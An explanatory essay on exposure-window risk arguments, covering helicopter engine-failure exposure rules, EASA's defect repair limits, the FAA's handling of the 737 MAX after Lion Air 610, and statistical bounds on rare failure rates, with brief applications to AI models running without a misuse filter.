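# Exposure-window arguments: running a technology without a safeguard because failures are rare, and when the argument fails for AI systems

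## What an exposure-window argument says, and how helicopter rules use it

An exposure-window argument is a claim that a system may run without one of its safeguards because the failure in question is rare and the unprotected time is short. A safeguard is any measure that prevents a failure or limits its harm, such as a safe landing site, a second engine or a filter that blocks misuse of an AI model. The person making the argument multiplies a failure rate (expected failures per hour, flight or request) by the exposure window, which is the period, or the number of uses, during which the system runs without the safeguard. The system may run if the product does not exceed a safety target, which is the highest probability of the harmful event that the responsible authority accepts for that window.

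An AI developer might reason this way about a model that has to run for an hour while its misuse filter is down. Aviation regulators already do so for helicopters, and they publish the risk target, the failure rate and the number of seconds allowed.

### Seconds without a safe way down

A twin-engined helicopter that loses an engine can normally either fly on with the other one or land at once on a surface where the pilot can reasonably expect nobody to get hurt. During some take-offs and landings, neither is possible for a few seconds, because the helicopter is too low and slow to climb away on one engine and has only trees, rocks or houses beneath it.

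The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets baseline aviation standards worldwide, requires a helicopter to fly only where a safe forced landing is possible if it could not safely continue after an engine failure. The same standard lets each state write exceptions. Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) calls its exception "performance class 2 with exposure" and explains it to operators in an advisory circular, *Performance Class 2 with exposure operations* (2025). The United Kingdom's Civil Aviation Authority (UK CAA) has a parallel rule, *CAT.POL.H.305 Operations without an assured safe forced landing capability*, which requires operators to get approval before flying this way.

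CASA lists ordinary situations: a take-off over bush, swamp or public roads, a vertical take-off from a football field, and a departure from a large hospital helipad by a helicopter too heavy to cope with losing an engine. The football field itself is suitable for landing, but a helicopter flying slowly some way above it has too little height and speed to land safely if an engine stops. The example in UK CAA's *GM1 CAT.POL.H.400(c) General* is a clearing ringed by fences, wires or high trees. The pilot climbs out steeply or vertically, and a safe forced landing must again be possible by the time the helicopter reaches 200 feet or its best climbing speed.

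Landings on offshore platforms also have such a gap. The UK CAA's *GM1 CAT.POL.H.310 & CAT.POL.H.325 Take-off and landing* describes an approach over hostile surroundings. At first the pilot can respond to an engine failure by flying away, and near the end the helicopter will reach the deck even if an engine fails. For the exposed seconds in between, the CAA treats an engine failure as "extremely remote" and accepts that a safe forced landing may not be possible.

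CASA's *Part 133 (Australian Air Transport Operations—Rotorcraft) Manual of Standards 2020* (2020) defines "exposure time" as the period, in still air, during which a helicopter with one engine out may be unable either to make a safe forced landing or to continue the flight safely. On take-off, this period starts when the helicopter can no longer get back to a suitable landing area, and ends when it could climb on one engine steeply enough to follow the obstacle-free path ahead. On landing, it starts at a defined point on the approach, after which continuing on one engine may no longer be safe, and ends when the helicopter could land safely. Exposure time is thus an exposure window in the general sense, with its start and end determined by what the helicopter could do if an engine failed at that moment.

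### The nine-second calculation

Both regulators start from the same safety target and engine failure rate. The target is a chance of 5 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 20 million, that an engine fails during the exposed part of one take-off or landing. The failure rate is one per 100,000 engine hours. According to the UK CAA's *GM1 CAT.POL.H.420 Helicopter operations over a hostile environment*, the Joint Aviation Authorities, a former association of European regulators, assumed roughly that rate for turbine engines when they first introduced exposure into their rules. From it they derived exposure times of about 9 seconds for a helicopter with two engines and 18 seconds for a helicopter with one.

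One engine failure per 100,000 hours is one per 360 million seconds. A single engine therefore reaches a failure probability of one in 20 million after 360,000,000 ÷ 20,000,000 = 18 seconds. A twin-engine helicopter reaches the same probability in 9 seconds, because either engine may fail.

A second engine shortens the window, even though it is a safeguard for most of the flight, when the helicopter can fly home on it if the other fails. During the exposed seconds, one engine cannot keep the helicopter safely in the air, so the second engine only adds another part that might break to the calculation.

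CASA sets out the calculation as a formula with two further factors:

Tmax = (100,000 × 3,600 × k × RA) / (n × PR × F)

Tmax is the longest permitted exposure time in seconds. The product 100,000 × 3,600 converts 100,000 hours into seconds. RA is the safety target, n is the number of engines, and PR is the number of failures per 100,000 hours. The confidence factor k is between 0 and 1, and F is a "high power correction factor". CASA sets both to 1.

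Either of those two settings could have made the window shorter. A regulator with less than full confidence in the recorded failure rate could set k to 0.5, which would cut the window from nine seconds to four and a half. F allows for engines that fail more often at high power. An engine's record covers all its running hours, many of them in steady cruise, but during the exposed seconds the engines run at high power, most of all in a vertical climb out of a clearing. If engines failed twice as often at take-off power as they do on average, F would be 2 and the window would again be four and a half seconds. With both factors at 1, the calculation makes no explicit allowance for a doubtful record or for more frequent failures at high power.

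| Engines | Failures per 100,000 engine hours | k | F | Longest window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 seconds |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 18 seconds |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 36 seconds |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 seconds |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 seconds |

The regulators' guidance contains the first three results; the last two rows show what the unused factors would do.

More reliable engines allow the 36-second exposure. If the manufacturer's data show 0.25 sudden power losses per 100,000 hours, a quarter of the standard rate, the helicopter can be exposed for four times as long and still meet the target. An operator with only a letter confirming that the type meets the standard limit, without the actual rate, is limited to nine seconds. CASA forbids exposure times longer than 36 seconds in the Manual, and in the circular it rules out using a rate below 0.25 in the calculation, however good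 the engine's record.

That ceiling matters because a longer window uses up a hidden margin. Suppose a twin's engines each fail at a true rate of 0.25 per 100,000 hours. With a nine-second window, the risk is 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ per event, a quarter of what the target allows. If the operator uses the good record to justify a 36-second window, the risk rises to the target of 5 × 10⁻⁸, and any underestimate of the failure rate would put the helicopter over it. For an engine with a rate of 0.1, the formula alone would allow 90 seconds. The ceiling limits the window to 36 seconds, at a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸, which keeps some margin for engines that fail so rarely that their rate is hard to estimate.

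The target limits the chance of an engine failure, and CASA assumes that any such failure in the window would cause serious injury, deaths or the loss of the helicopter. CASA acknowledges that people have survived forced landings in terrible places through exceptional skill or luck, but the calculation does not include that possibility.

The argument soon fails outside take-off and landing. A single-engined helicopter crossing hostile terrain for an hour has a risk of about 1 in 100,000 of an engine failure with nowhere safe to land. That is 200 times the target for a take-off, and no plausible improvement in engines would close the gap. For such flights, the UK CAA therefore asks for evidence that other means of transport would be more dangerous, or that there is no economic case for replacing single-engined helicopters with twins. These may be good reasons to fly, but they are not exposure-window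 arguments because they don't depend on the unprotected time being short.

### The general form

The same reasoning works for any failure with a constant rate. Write λ for the rate and t for the time without the safeguard. Cut t into a very large number of equal slices. The chance of a failure in any one slice is λ times the length of the slice, and to get through the window unharmed the system has to get through every slice. As the slices become shorter, the chance of getting through all of them approaches e^(−λt), where e is the constant 2.718. Hence:

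probability of at least one failure = 1 − e^(−λt)

When λt is small, this is very nearly λt. MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements*, an essay about airliner certification on a personal website, uses the same constant-rate model and shortcut. For the helicopter, λ is 2 in 100,000 per hour (two engines) and t is 9/3,600 of an hour, so the product is 5 × 10⁻⁸. The exact probability differs from this by about one part in 40 million. When the product is 0.1, the exact probability is 0.095, and when the product is 1, it is 0.63. The shortcut always overestimates the probability, so it cannot make a window look safer than it is.

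Those larger values matter once exposures add up. The helicopter target applies to each event, so a flight with an exposed take-off and an exposed landing incurs the risk twice. If 20 million exposed events each carry the full 5 × 10⁻⁸ risk of engine failure, the expected number of failures is one, and the chance of at least one is 63 percent. The permitted number of seconds does not depend on how many such take-offs an operator makes each year.

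It is easier to count uses than hours for a system that people use in separate instances, such as an AI model that answers requests. If each use fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is close to n × p when n × p is small.

Choosing the right t can take some care, especially when a part can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a backup component fails once per million hours, and each flight lasts nine hours. If mechanics test it before every flight, the chance that it has failed by the end of a flight is 9 in a million. If nobody tests it for 1,000 flights, the chance by the end of the last one is about 9 in 1,000. We should measure t from the last time somebody knew the component worked, so it may be much longer than the current flight.

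### What the multiplication takes for granted

The argument first requires a known failure rate. For helicopter engines, manufacturers keep records of sudden power losses, and CASA judges new engines, which have no such history, case by case. The multiplication doesn't show whether λ was measured or guessed, because a rate of one in 100,000 hours yields nine seconds either way.

The failure rate during the window must also match the measured rate, which a correct average does not guarantee. MathPages points out that some failures happen mainly in one phase of flight, and that the mean rate over a flight still gives the right probability for the whole flight. That rate may be wrong for nine particular seconds, and F corrects for this. Wear and poor maintenance can shift the rate over longer periods, so the approvals require maintenance and monitoring.

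The argument requires that the chance of failure not depend on whether the safeguard is there. A turbine is no more likely to break above a swamp than above a runway, except that a steep climb may need extra power. An engine also can't choose to fail in the nine seconds when failure would do the most damage. For a system that could, the average failure rate over all hours would be the wrong number to multiply by the length of the window, and shortening the window would help only if that made it harder to find or use.

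A shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, might stop both engines of a twin-engine helicopter. This does not make the nine-second figure too generous for a single exposed take-off, because one engine failure is already enough for disaster, and adding the two engines' failure rates can only overstate the chance that at least one fails. Shared causes do matter in the rest of the flight, where the second engine is the safeguard, because they can stop both engines together. Across a fleet, one bad batch of fuel could bring down several helicopters on the same day, even if the long-run average number of failures stayed as predicted.

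Lastly, the harm from each failure has to be limited, because λt is a probability that doesn't measure harm and is the same over an empty field as over a town. CASA accounts for harm separately. It warns operators that exposure may be acceptable at a rural heliport but unacceptable in a dense city, and it refuses night passenger operations with exposure over populous areas unless the operator has authority to use night-vision systems. Even the worst case is normally limited to the loss of one helicopter, the people in it and some people beneath it.

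Each of these conditions may be hard to meet for an AI model that runs as many identical copies. A new model has little record from which to estimate a failure rate, an update or a new kind of use can change that rate, and someone who wants to misuse the model can wait until the filter is off. Because all the copies have the same weights (the numbers that training produced), an input that makes one copy fail may make the others fail too, and the total harm can then be far larger than that of any single failure in the record.

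## Set the longest permitted window, and test it on the Boeing 737 MAX

The nine-second rule for helicopters limits the risk of one take-off or landing. A defect found in an airliner already in service exposes passengers to risk for much longer, because repairing a whole fleet may take months and grounding it in the meantime would deprive the public of flights. *21.A.1 Scope*, a collection of rules and guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), includes a method for calculating how long the aircraft may keep flying. The United Kingdom has the same guidance.

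### A lifetime budget for defects

EASA's target for large passenger aeroplanes is at most one catastrophe per 10 million flying hours (10⁻⁷ per hour) from airworthiness causes, meaning faults in the aircraft rather than, say, in how the crew flies it. Over a typical design life of 60,000 hours, this target allows each aircraft a total risk of 60,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.006, or six in 1,000.

Defects can use up that allowance quickly. If an aircraft spent a tenth of its life at ten times the normal risk, its average risk would nearly double (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9). EASA thinks this increase may be more than the public should bear, and suggests that defects should add no more than a third to the risk of the basic design. Three quarters of the lifetime allowance (0.0045) then covers the basic design, and one quarter (0.0015) covers all flight with a known defect.

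EASA expects about ten such periods in an aircraft's life. Each defect therefore gets a tenth of 0.0015, which is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, or about one chance in 6,700 of losing the aircraft before the repair. If the defect causes catastrophes at a rate of λ per hour, the longest permitted window is

t = (1.5 × 10⁻⁴) / λ

This gives 1,500 hours at 10⁻⁷ per hour and 150 hours at 10⁻⁶ per hour. EASA's table converts these hours into calendar time for an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year.

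| Catastrophes per hour due to the defect | Average flying time before repair | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,750 hours | 15 months |
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,000 hours | 12 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1,500 hours | 6 months |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 750 hours | 3 months |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 300 hours | 6 weeks |
| 10⁻⁶ | 150 hours | 3 weeks |
| 10⁻⁵ | 15 hours | Return to base |

The hours are an average over the affected aircraft. If mechanics work through a fleet at a steady pace and finish after 3,000 flying hours, the average wait is 1,500 hours, and a defect with a rate of 10⁻⁷ meets the limit. The last aircraft repaired is still exposed to twice the intended risk.

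EASA also specifies which aircraft to include in the average. Suppose a bad batch of parts went into 50 of 500 aircraft, giving each of the 50 a catastrophe rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the airline knows which aircraft are affected, those 50 may fly an average of 150 hours each. Averaging the risk over all 500 would give a rate of 10⁻⁷ and a window of 1,500 hours, and anyone who boarded one of the 50 would face ten times the intended risk. If nobody can tell which aircraft have the bad parts, EASA permits the averaging, because every passenger then has the same chance of boarding an affected one.

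The method leaves much to judgment. EASA says only that an increase of one third "would probably be acceptable", and a regulator could defend a smaller or larger fraction. EASA treats the result as a theoretical maximum, which an airline shouldn't use to delay a repair it could make sooner without great expense or disruption. EASA accepts that a regulator should consider what the public loses when aircraft stop flying, but it rules out any option that would break the safety target significantly and for a long time, even if that option compares well on cost.

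### Limits for one flight and for the whole fleet

The division always gives some permitted time, however dangerous the defect. With a catastrophe rate of one in 1,000 per hour, it would still allow a nine-minute flight. That flight would stay within the aircraft's lifetime risk budget, but it would expose the passengers to a risk that nobody would normally ask them to take.

EASA therefore adds a ceiling of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 20 times the target. At the ceiling, the budget allows 75 hours, or about nine days of normal flying. Fatal accidents from all causes, including crew errors and weather, happen about once per million hours, so a defect at the ceiling is twice as dangerous as all other causes combined. Above the ceiling, the airline has to ground the aircraft, except for specially authorised flights to return it to base empty, so it can't use the 15 hours in the last row of the table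 for ordinary service.

The budget for each aircraft also doesn't depend on the size of the fleet. If 100 aircraft each use their full 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, the chance of losing at least one is about 0.015. If 2,000 aircraft do, the expected number of losses is 0.3. EASA limits the probability of a catastrophe anywhere in the affected fleet to 0.1 during the repair period. This limit is stricter than the budget for each aircraft in fleets of more than about 670 (0.1 ÷ 0.00015 ≈ 667), and it would matter early for an AI model that runs that many copies.

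For N aircraft, the longest average window is then the smaller of two numbers, provided that λ is no more than 2 × 10⁻⁶:

(1.5 × 10⁻⁴) / λ  and  0.1 / (N × λ)

With a defect rate of 10⁻⁷, a fleet of 500 gets the full 1,500 hours. A fleet of 2,000 gets 500 hours, and a fleet of 4,800 gets 208.

### How permitted windows add up

A fleet of 667 aircraft that uses its full allowance has a 10 percent chance of a crash during one repair period. Over ten periods, the expected number of crashes is one, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. The basic design risk adds three expected crashes over the life of the fleet (667 × 0.0045). The repair periods therefore raise the expected number of crashes from three to four, the one-third increase that EASA set out to allow.

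The total of four expected crashes assumes only ten defects. With thirty, each repaired exactly on time, defects would cause three expected crashes instead of one, raising the total to six. An engineer handling a single defect would see nothing wrong, because each of the thirty calculations would meet the limits. Somebody has to keep a running total for each aircraft and stop approving full-length windows once the allowance is used up.

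An aircraft can have more than one defect at once, so engineers need to add the defects' rates before they consult the table. A single defect with a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ is below the ceiling for a flight, but an aircraft with two such defects has a combined rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and should stay on the ground.

Everything so far takes λ as given. EASA tells engineers to first reduce the risk through inspections, crew drills or route restrictions, then identify which aircraft still carry it and estimate the remaining rate with "reasonably cautious assumptions". When engineers rely on an instruction to pilots to reduce the risk, λ depends on how many pilots will manage to follow it.

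### The 737 MAX after the Lion Air crash

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operating as Lion Air flight 610 crashed, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had overstated the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. In response, flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down. According to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counteract it.

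The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive on 7 November. It told crews to follow their existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, a failure in which the horizontal surface at the tail moves without a command from the pilots. The directive listed warning signs but did not mention MCAS. Most MAX pilots first learned that the software existed from a message Boeing sent to airlines three days later.

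The aircraft's design could not tolerate one bad sensor. Until Boeing supplied new software, the pilots had to serve as the safeguard.

In early December, FAA engineers used the agency's Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology to estimate the risk of letting the fleet fly in the meantime. They assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly if MCAS activated in error. They calculated that, even with the directive in force, the uncorrected defect could cause more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the 30-year life of a fleet they expected to reach 4,800 aircraft. They also expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. The aircraft kept flying after an FAA review board considered the analysis on 11 December.

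Boeing kept delivering the 737 MAX, and by March 2019 it had added nearly 150 to the fleet, for a total of 387. On 10 March, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing everyone on board and bringing the deaths in the two accidents to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

### The forecast and the European table

The figure of fifteen crashes assumed that nobody would ever repair the defect, whereas the FAA was deciding whether a much smaller fleet could keep flying for some months until a repair. The FAA did not use EASA's table for that decision, but a rough conversion, which is not an FAA calculation, gives an idea of what the table would have allowed.

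If each of 4,800 aircraft flies for 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 288 million hours. Fifteen crashes over those hours is a rate of 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If each aircraft instead flies 3,000 hours a year for the full 30 years, the rate is 3.5 × 10⁻⁸. At 5 × 10⁻⁸, the table permits an average of 3,000 hours, or 12 months, and July 2019 was only eight or nine months after the Lion Air crash.

The other two limits would not have stopped the flights either. The forecast crash rate was a fortieth of the ceiling for a single flight. If deliveries had continued at the same pace until July, the fleet would have flown about 800,000 hours, with a 0.04 chance of a crash, less than half the fleet limit. On the FAA's estimate, the European guidance would therefore have allowed the flights to continue until the new software was ready.

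At a hearing in December 2019, Peter DeFazio, chair of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, objected that the risk did not meet the FAA's criterion of 10⁻⁹ (recorded in the committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). The forecast rate was about 50 times higher than that criterion. In the European rules, however, 10⁻⁹ per hour is the design limit for a single catastrophic failure condition. The repair table is for defects that have already broken such a limit, and its rates begin at 4 × 10⁻⁸. DeFazio's objection shows that the aircraft needed a repair, which the FAA accepted, but it doesn't show how soon the repair was needed.

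The crashes suggest a much higher rate. About 240 aircraft were in service when Lion Air 610 crashed, and 387 when Ethiopian 302 crashed 132 days later. At EASA's typical 3,000 hours a year per aircraft, an average fleet of 313 would have flown roughly 340,000 hours between the two accidents. One crash in that time is a rate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, nearly 60 times the forecast and above the ceiling at which European guidance calls for grounding. At 4,000 hours a year per aircraft, the rate would be 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, still above the ceiling.

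The FAA could have made a similar estimate before the second crash. If the fleet grew evenly from the MAX's certification in March 2017 until the Lion Air crash, it flew about 600,000 hours, which gives a rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per hour. At that rate, the limit in the table is 90 hours, or about 11 days. A single crash gives only a very loose estimate, and the FAA had since issued a directive telling pilots what to do. But to reduce the rate from 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁸, the directive had to prevent about 97 percent of crashes.

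### One crew in a hundred

Suppose the FAA forecast crashes by multiplying the rate of false MCAS activations by the chance that a crew would fail to cope. With a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and a one-in-100 chance of failure, false activations would happen at 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or once every 200,000 hours. That gives an expected 1.7 activations in the 340,000 hours between the accidents, so the FAA should have expected one or two more crews to face the fault by March. The case for continued flight would then have depended almost entirely on whether those crews would cope.

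Keeping the same activation rate, we can see how the permitted window changes with the assumption about crews.

| Crews that fail to cope | Crashes per hour | Longest average window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 12 months |
| 2 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 6 months |
| 4 in 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 months |
| 10 in 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 weeks |
| 40 in 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 days |
| 50 in 100 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | None |

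If 98 crews in 100 could handle the fault instead of 99, a fix in July 2019 would have come too late. Few people could tell those two rates apart by judgment alone, and the FAA was dealing with a fault that most pilots had never practised handling.

Evidence suggested that the true figure might be far worse. In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to recognise and react to a runaway stabilizer within four seconds. In late 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA.

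The committee calls the 99-in-100 assumption a gross overestimate. One slow test pilot doesn't prove that, because we would need to know how many pilots tried the same exercise and succeeded. Still, the slow response was a good reason to try the exercise with more crews. If only one crew in 100 fails, a trial with 20 crews has an 18 percent chance of producing at least one failure. If one in ten fails, the chance is 88 percent, and if half fail, it is almost certain. A trial of that size couldn't have confirmed the 99 percent figure, but it would probably have shown if the true success rate was far lower.

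The directive may also have helped less than the FAA hoped. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who studies how people work with machines, told the committee that the directive gave pilots a long list of possible symptoms that did not single out an MCAS failure. She wrote that the cockpit signs differed considerably from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer, which slowed the diagnosis. The directive also required no MCAS training.

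When engineers are deciding whether a crew's error points to an unsafe design, EASA says they should ask whether pilots understand the system and its logic after standard training, whether the manuals are clear, and whether similar events have happened before. An aircraft's certificate also rests on assumptions about crew skill, which EASA says experience in service may disprove. Standard training for the MAX had left out MCAS.

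### The defence of the decision

Boeing and the FAA both argued that pilots are part of the system. At a meeting with American Airlines pilots in November 2018, a Boeing official rejected the claim that one bad sensor could bring down the aircraft, because a trained pilot was there to correct the software. Boeing's representatives said the remedy for a runaway stabilizer was the same whatever the cause. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, later told House investigators that the agency relies on pilots in many other situations. He believed that FAA staff had used the risk method correctly, and noted that the redesign of MCAS had started right after the first accident.

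This argument has some merit, because every airliner has some failures that only its crew can deal with, and a regulator that refused to rely on pilots would have to ground them all. The FAA had also quantified the risk and expected a repair. But relying on pilots to handle a particular failure requires evidence that they can do so in the time available. Pilots' general competence, or a good record with ordinary runaway stabilizers, was weak evidence that they could handle a fault that came with other alarms and kept returning.

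Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, defended his predecessors by saying they had not known the root cause of the Lion Air accident. His later written answers to the committee weaken that defence, because they confirm that the FAA knew after the accident that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down, and that by the time of the directive it had decided to require a design change. Even if the cause had been unclear, that would have been a reason to assume a higher failure rate. Dickson said the FAA had left MCAS out of the directive because it feared that a name found in none of the pilots' manuals would confuse them in an emergency.

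Boeing and the FAA also pointed to compliance. In December 2018, Boeing told the FAA that it had found no breach of process in its development of MCAS, although it had not analysed false sensor data in one of its main failure assessments. A draft FAA review in February 2019 also found no violations of the rules. EASA notes that an aircraft that meets every requirement may still have an unsafe condition, so a finding of compliance can't replace an estimate of the failure rate.

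The length of the wait was also a forecast. At the November meeting, the Boeing official thought the software changes might take about six weeks. In December, the FAA expected them by July. The MAX was still grounded in September 2020, partly because engineers had found further problems after the second crash. Without that crash, Boeing might have finished sooner, but even at the FAA's low estimate of the risk, a 12-month allowance would have run out in the autumn of 2019. The flights would not have ended on that date unless the FAA had made it a condition, because the calculation alone did not require them to stop.

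Some members of Congress thought the inquiry was unfair. Garret Graves, the senior Republican on the aviation subcommittee, complained at the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure hearing that the majority's investigation seemed intent on portraying the aviation system as corrupt or broken, and that the committee had not yet heard from the FAA officials who made the decisions during certification. That dispute affects how to read the report's harsher language about gambling with public safety, but the crew assumption and the forecast of crashes come from the FAA.

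### Bad luck or a bad input

A crash during an exposure window does not prove that the argument for the window was wrong. If the FAA's forecast was right, the chance of a crash in the 340,000 flight hours after Lion Air was 340,000 × 5 × 10⁻⁸, or 1.7 percent. A second calculation uses aircraft-years, so it doesn't require guessing how many hours the aircraft flew. The forecast of fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is about one per 9,600 aircraft-years, and the fleet accumulated about 113 aircraft-years between the two accidents, which gives 1.2 percent. If regulators approved 100 windows with this much risk, they should expect one or two to end in a crash.

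DeFazio told the hearing that the second accident had shown the FAA's analysis to be correct. The analysis did identify a dangerous defect, but it put the chance of a crash so soon at only 1 or 2 percent, so the crash gave that forecast little support.

Assuming that half of all crews would fail fits the events much better. It gives a crash rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and a 57 percent chance of a crash in the same period, about 34 times the chance under the FAA's forecast. Someone who had thought the FAA's figure ten times as likely as the 50 percent figure should, after the crash, have thought the 50 percent figure more than three times as likely as the FAA's. The crash could still have been bad luck, but a wrong input explains it better.

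The evidence for a bad input was also available at the time. By December 2018, one crew had already crashed after failing to counter MCAS, and most other pilots had only just heard of the software. Boeing also knew that its test pilot had responded slowly. The FAA apparently did not, so part of the fault is Boeing's for not passing that on.

The agency's method made such an error hard to catch. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published an outside review, *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). It found no apparent mechanism in the method for properly assessing how reliable crews are in a given situation. Most of the method's inputs had no stated uncertainty, and the handbook gave engineers no guidance on uncertainty. Some engineers chose to test how the result changed when they altered one input at a time, but they did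 not combine the uncertainties. The reviewers warned that this could mislead decision-makers.

The National Academies recommended that the FAA measure how crews perform in a wide range of conditions, calculate the uncertainty in its results where practical, and study whether independent experts could check important analyses. The reviewers had learned that the agency had only one recognised expert in the method. They also thought it critical that the head of the FAA and senior staff understand the results when an unsafe condition could have serious consequences. That may not have happened after the Lion Air crash. Bahrami told House investigators that he was not familiar with the details of the analysis.

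Even a crude allowance for doubt would have shortened the permitted window. Suppose the engineers had given a 70 percent chance to the FAA's assumption that one crew in 100 would fail, a 20 percent chance to one in ten, and a 10 percent chance to one in two. These weights are invented, but they still heavily favour the FAA's figure. The average chance that a crew fails would be 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.077, nearly eight times what the FAA assumed. The crash rate would become 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the longest window in the European table would fall from 12 months to about seven weeks. A window that opened at the Lion Air crash would have closed in mid-December 2018.

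## Estimate a rare failure rate from the record

The FAA had hardly any record of how airline crews handled a false MCAS activation, so its engineers had to assume a figure. Engineers who have a record of past use or testing can work from that instead, but the size of the record limits how low a failure rate they can claim, even if it contains no failures.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system has come through n trials without a failure. If each trial has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of a record this clean is (1 − p)^n. A high value of p would make the clean record surprising, so we can look for the value at which its chance falls to 5 percent:

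(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. Hence:

p ≈ 3 / n

Under the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. If 20 crews had all coped with a false MCAS activation in a simulator, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 14 percent (the rule's approximation gives 15). To support the FAA's figure of one crew in 100 failing, about 300 crews in a row would have had to succeed.

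The bound means if the true rate were above 3/n, a clean record would occur less than 5 percent of the time. It doesn't mean the rate is 95 percent likely to be below 3/n, because that probability also depends on what we had reason to believe before the trials. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but we can't establish that from a clean record alone. The bound rises to about 4.7/n with one failure in n trials and to 6.3/n with two.

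For the helicopter target of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per event, the rule requires 3 ÷ (5 × 10⁻⁸), or 60 million, exposed take-offs and landings without an engine failure. Regulators do not wait for that many, because they can use ordinary flying as evidence about the exposed seconds, provided that engines fail about as often in cruise as in a climb out of a clearing. Sixty million nine-second windows with two engines running add up to 300,000 engine hours, which a fleet of 300 twin-engine helicopters flying 500 hours each accumulates in a year.

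An AI developer would find it harder to borrow evidence this way, because millions of harmless answers about cooking or spreadsheets provide little evidence of how a model responds to someone who wants help with a weapon.

### Why testing runs out for software

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much confidence a period of perfect working can give. They started with an observer who knows nothing about the program, which we can represent by treating every failure rate λ as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, high rates have become less believable, and the probability density for λ is t₀ × e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours, e^(−λt), over that density gives

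chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing thus has an even chance of running for another 1,000. It would need to have run for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of lasting another billion.

The formula also gives a quick test for an exposure window of length t. After a clean record of length t₀, the chance of a failure in the window is about t/t₀, so meeting a target of 5 × 10⁻⁸ requires a clean record 20 million times as long as the window. To meet that target for one hour without a misuse filter, an AI developer would need 20 million hours of clean running without the filter. The rule of three would require 60 million. The two methods apply to slightly different questions, and Littlewood and Strigini note that their results generally agree to within a factor of ten.

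*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) calculates the testing time for a flight-control program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a program fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. One failure would still give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

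Engineers usually fix faults as they test, so they could try to measure how quickly a program improves and project the trend forward. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment in which one program's chance of failing on each input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the programmers removed its bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability once 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

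This is because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, and each later one is rarer and takes longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini report that, in tests of a command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to rule that out except another long run without failures.

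A developer might instead point to its earlier projects. If all n of them met their reliability targets, and the developer knows nothing else about its chances, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes, this is 90 percent, which leaves a 10 percent chance that the new system misses its target. Even this estimate assumes that the new project is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are.

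Computing has since become much cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that engineers could now simulate very long tests. The doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the checker can tell a right result from a wrong one. An AI developer can send a model 60 million test prompts, but no team of people could read all the answers, so another program would have to grade them. If the grader catches a fraction d of the failures, a clean result on n prompts supports a bound of 3/(d × n) on the failure rate. If the grader misses half the failures, the developer needs 120 million prompts instead of 60 million, and if it can't recognise the dangerous kind of failure at all, no number of prompts is enough.

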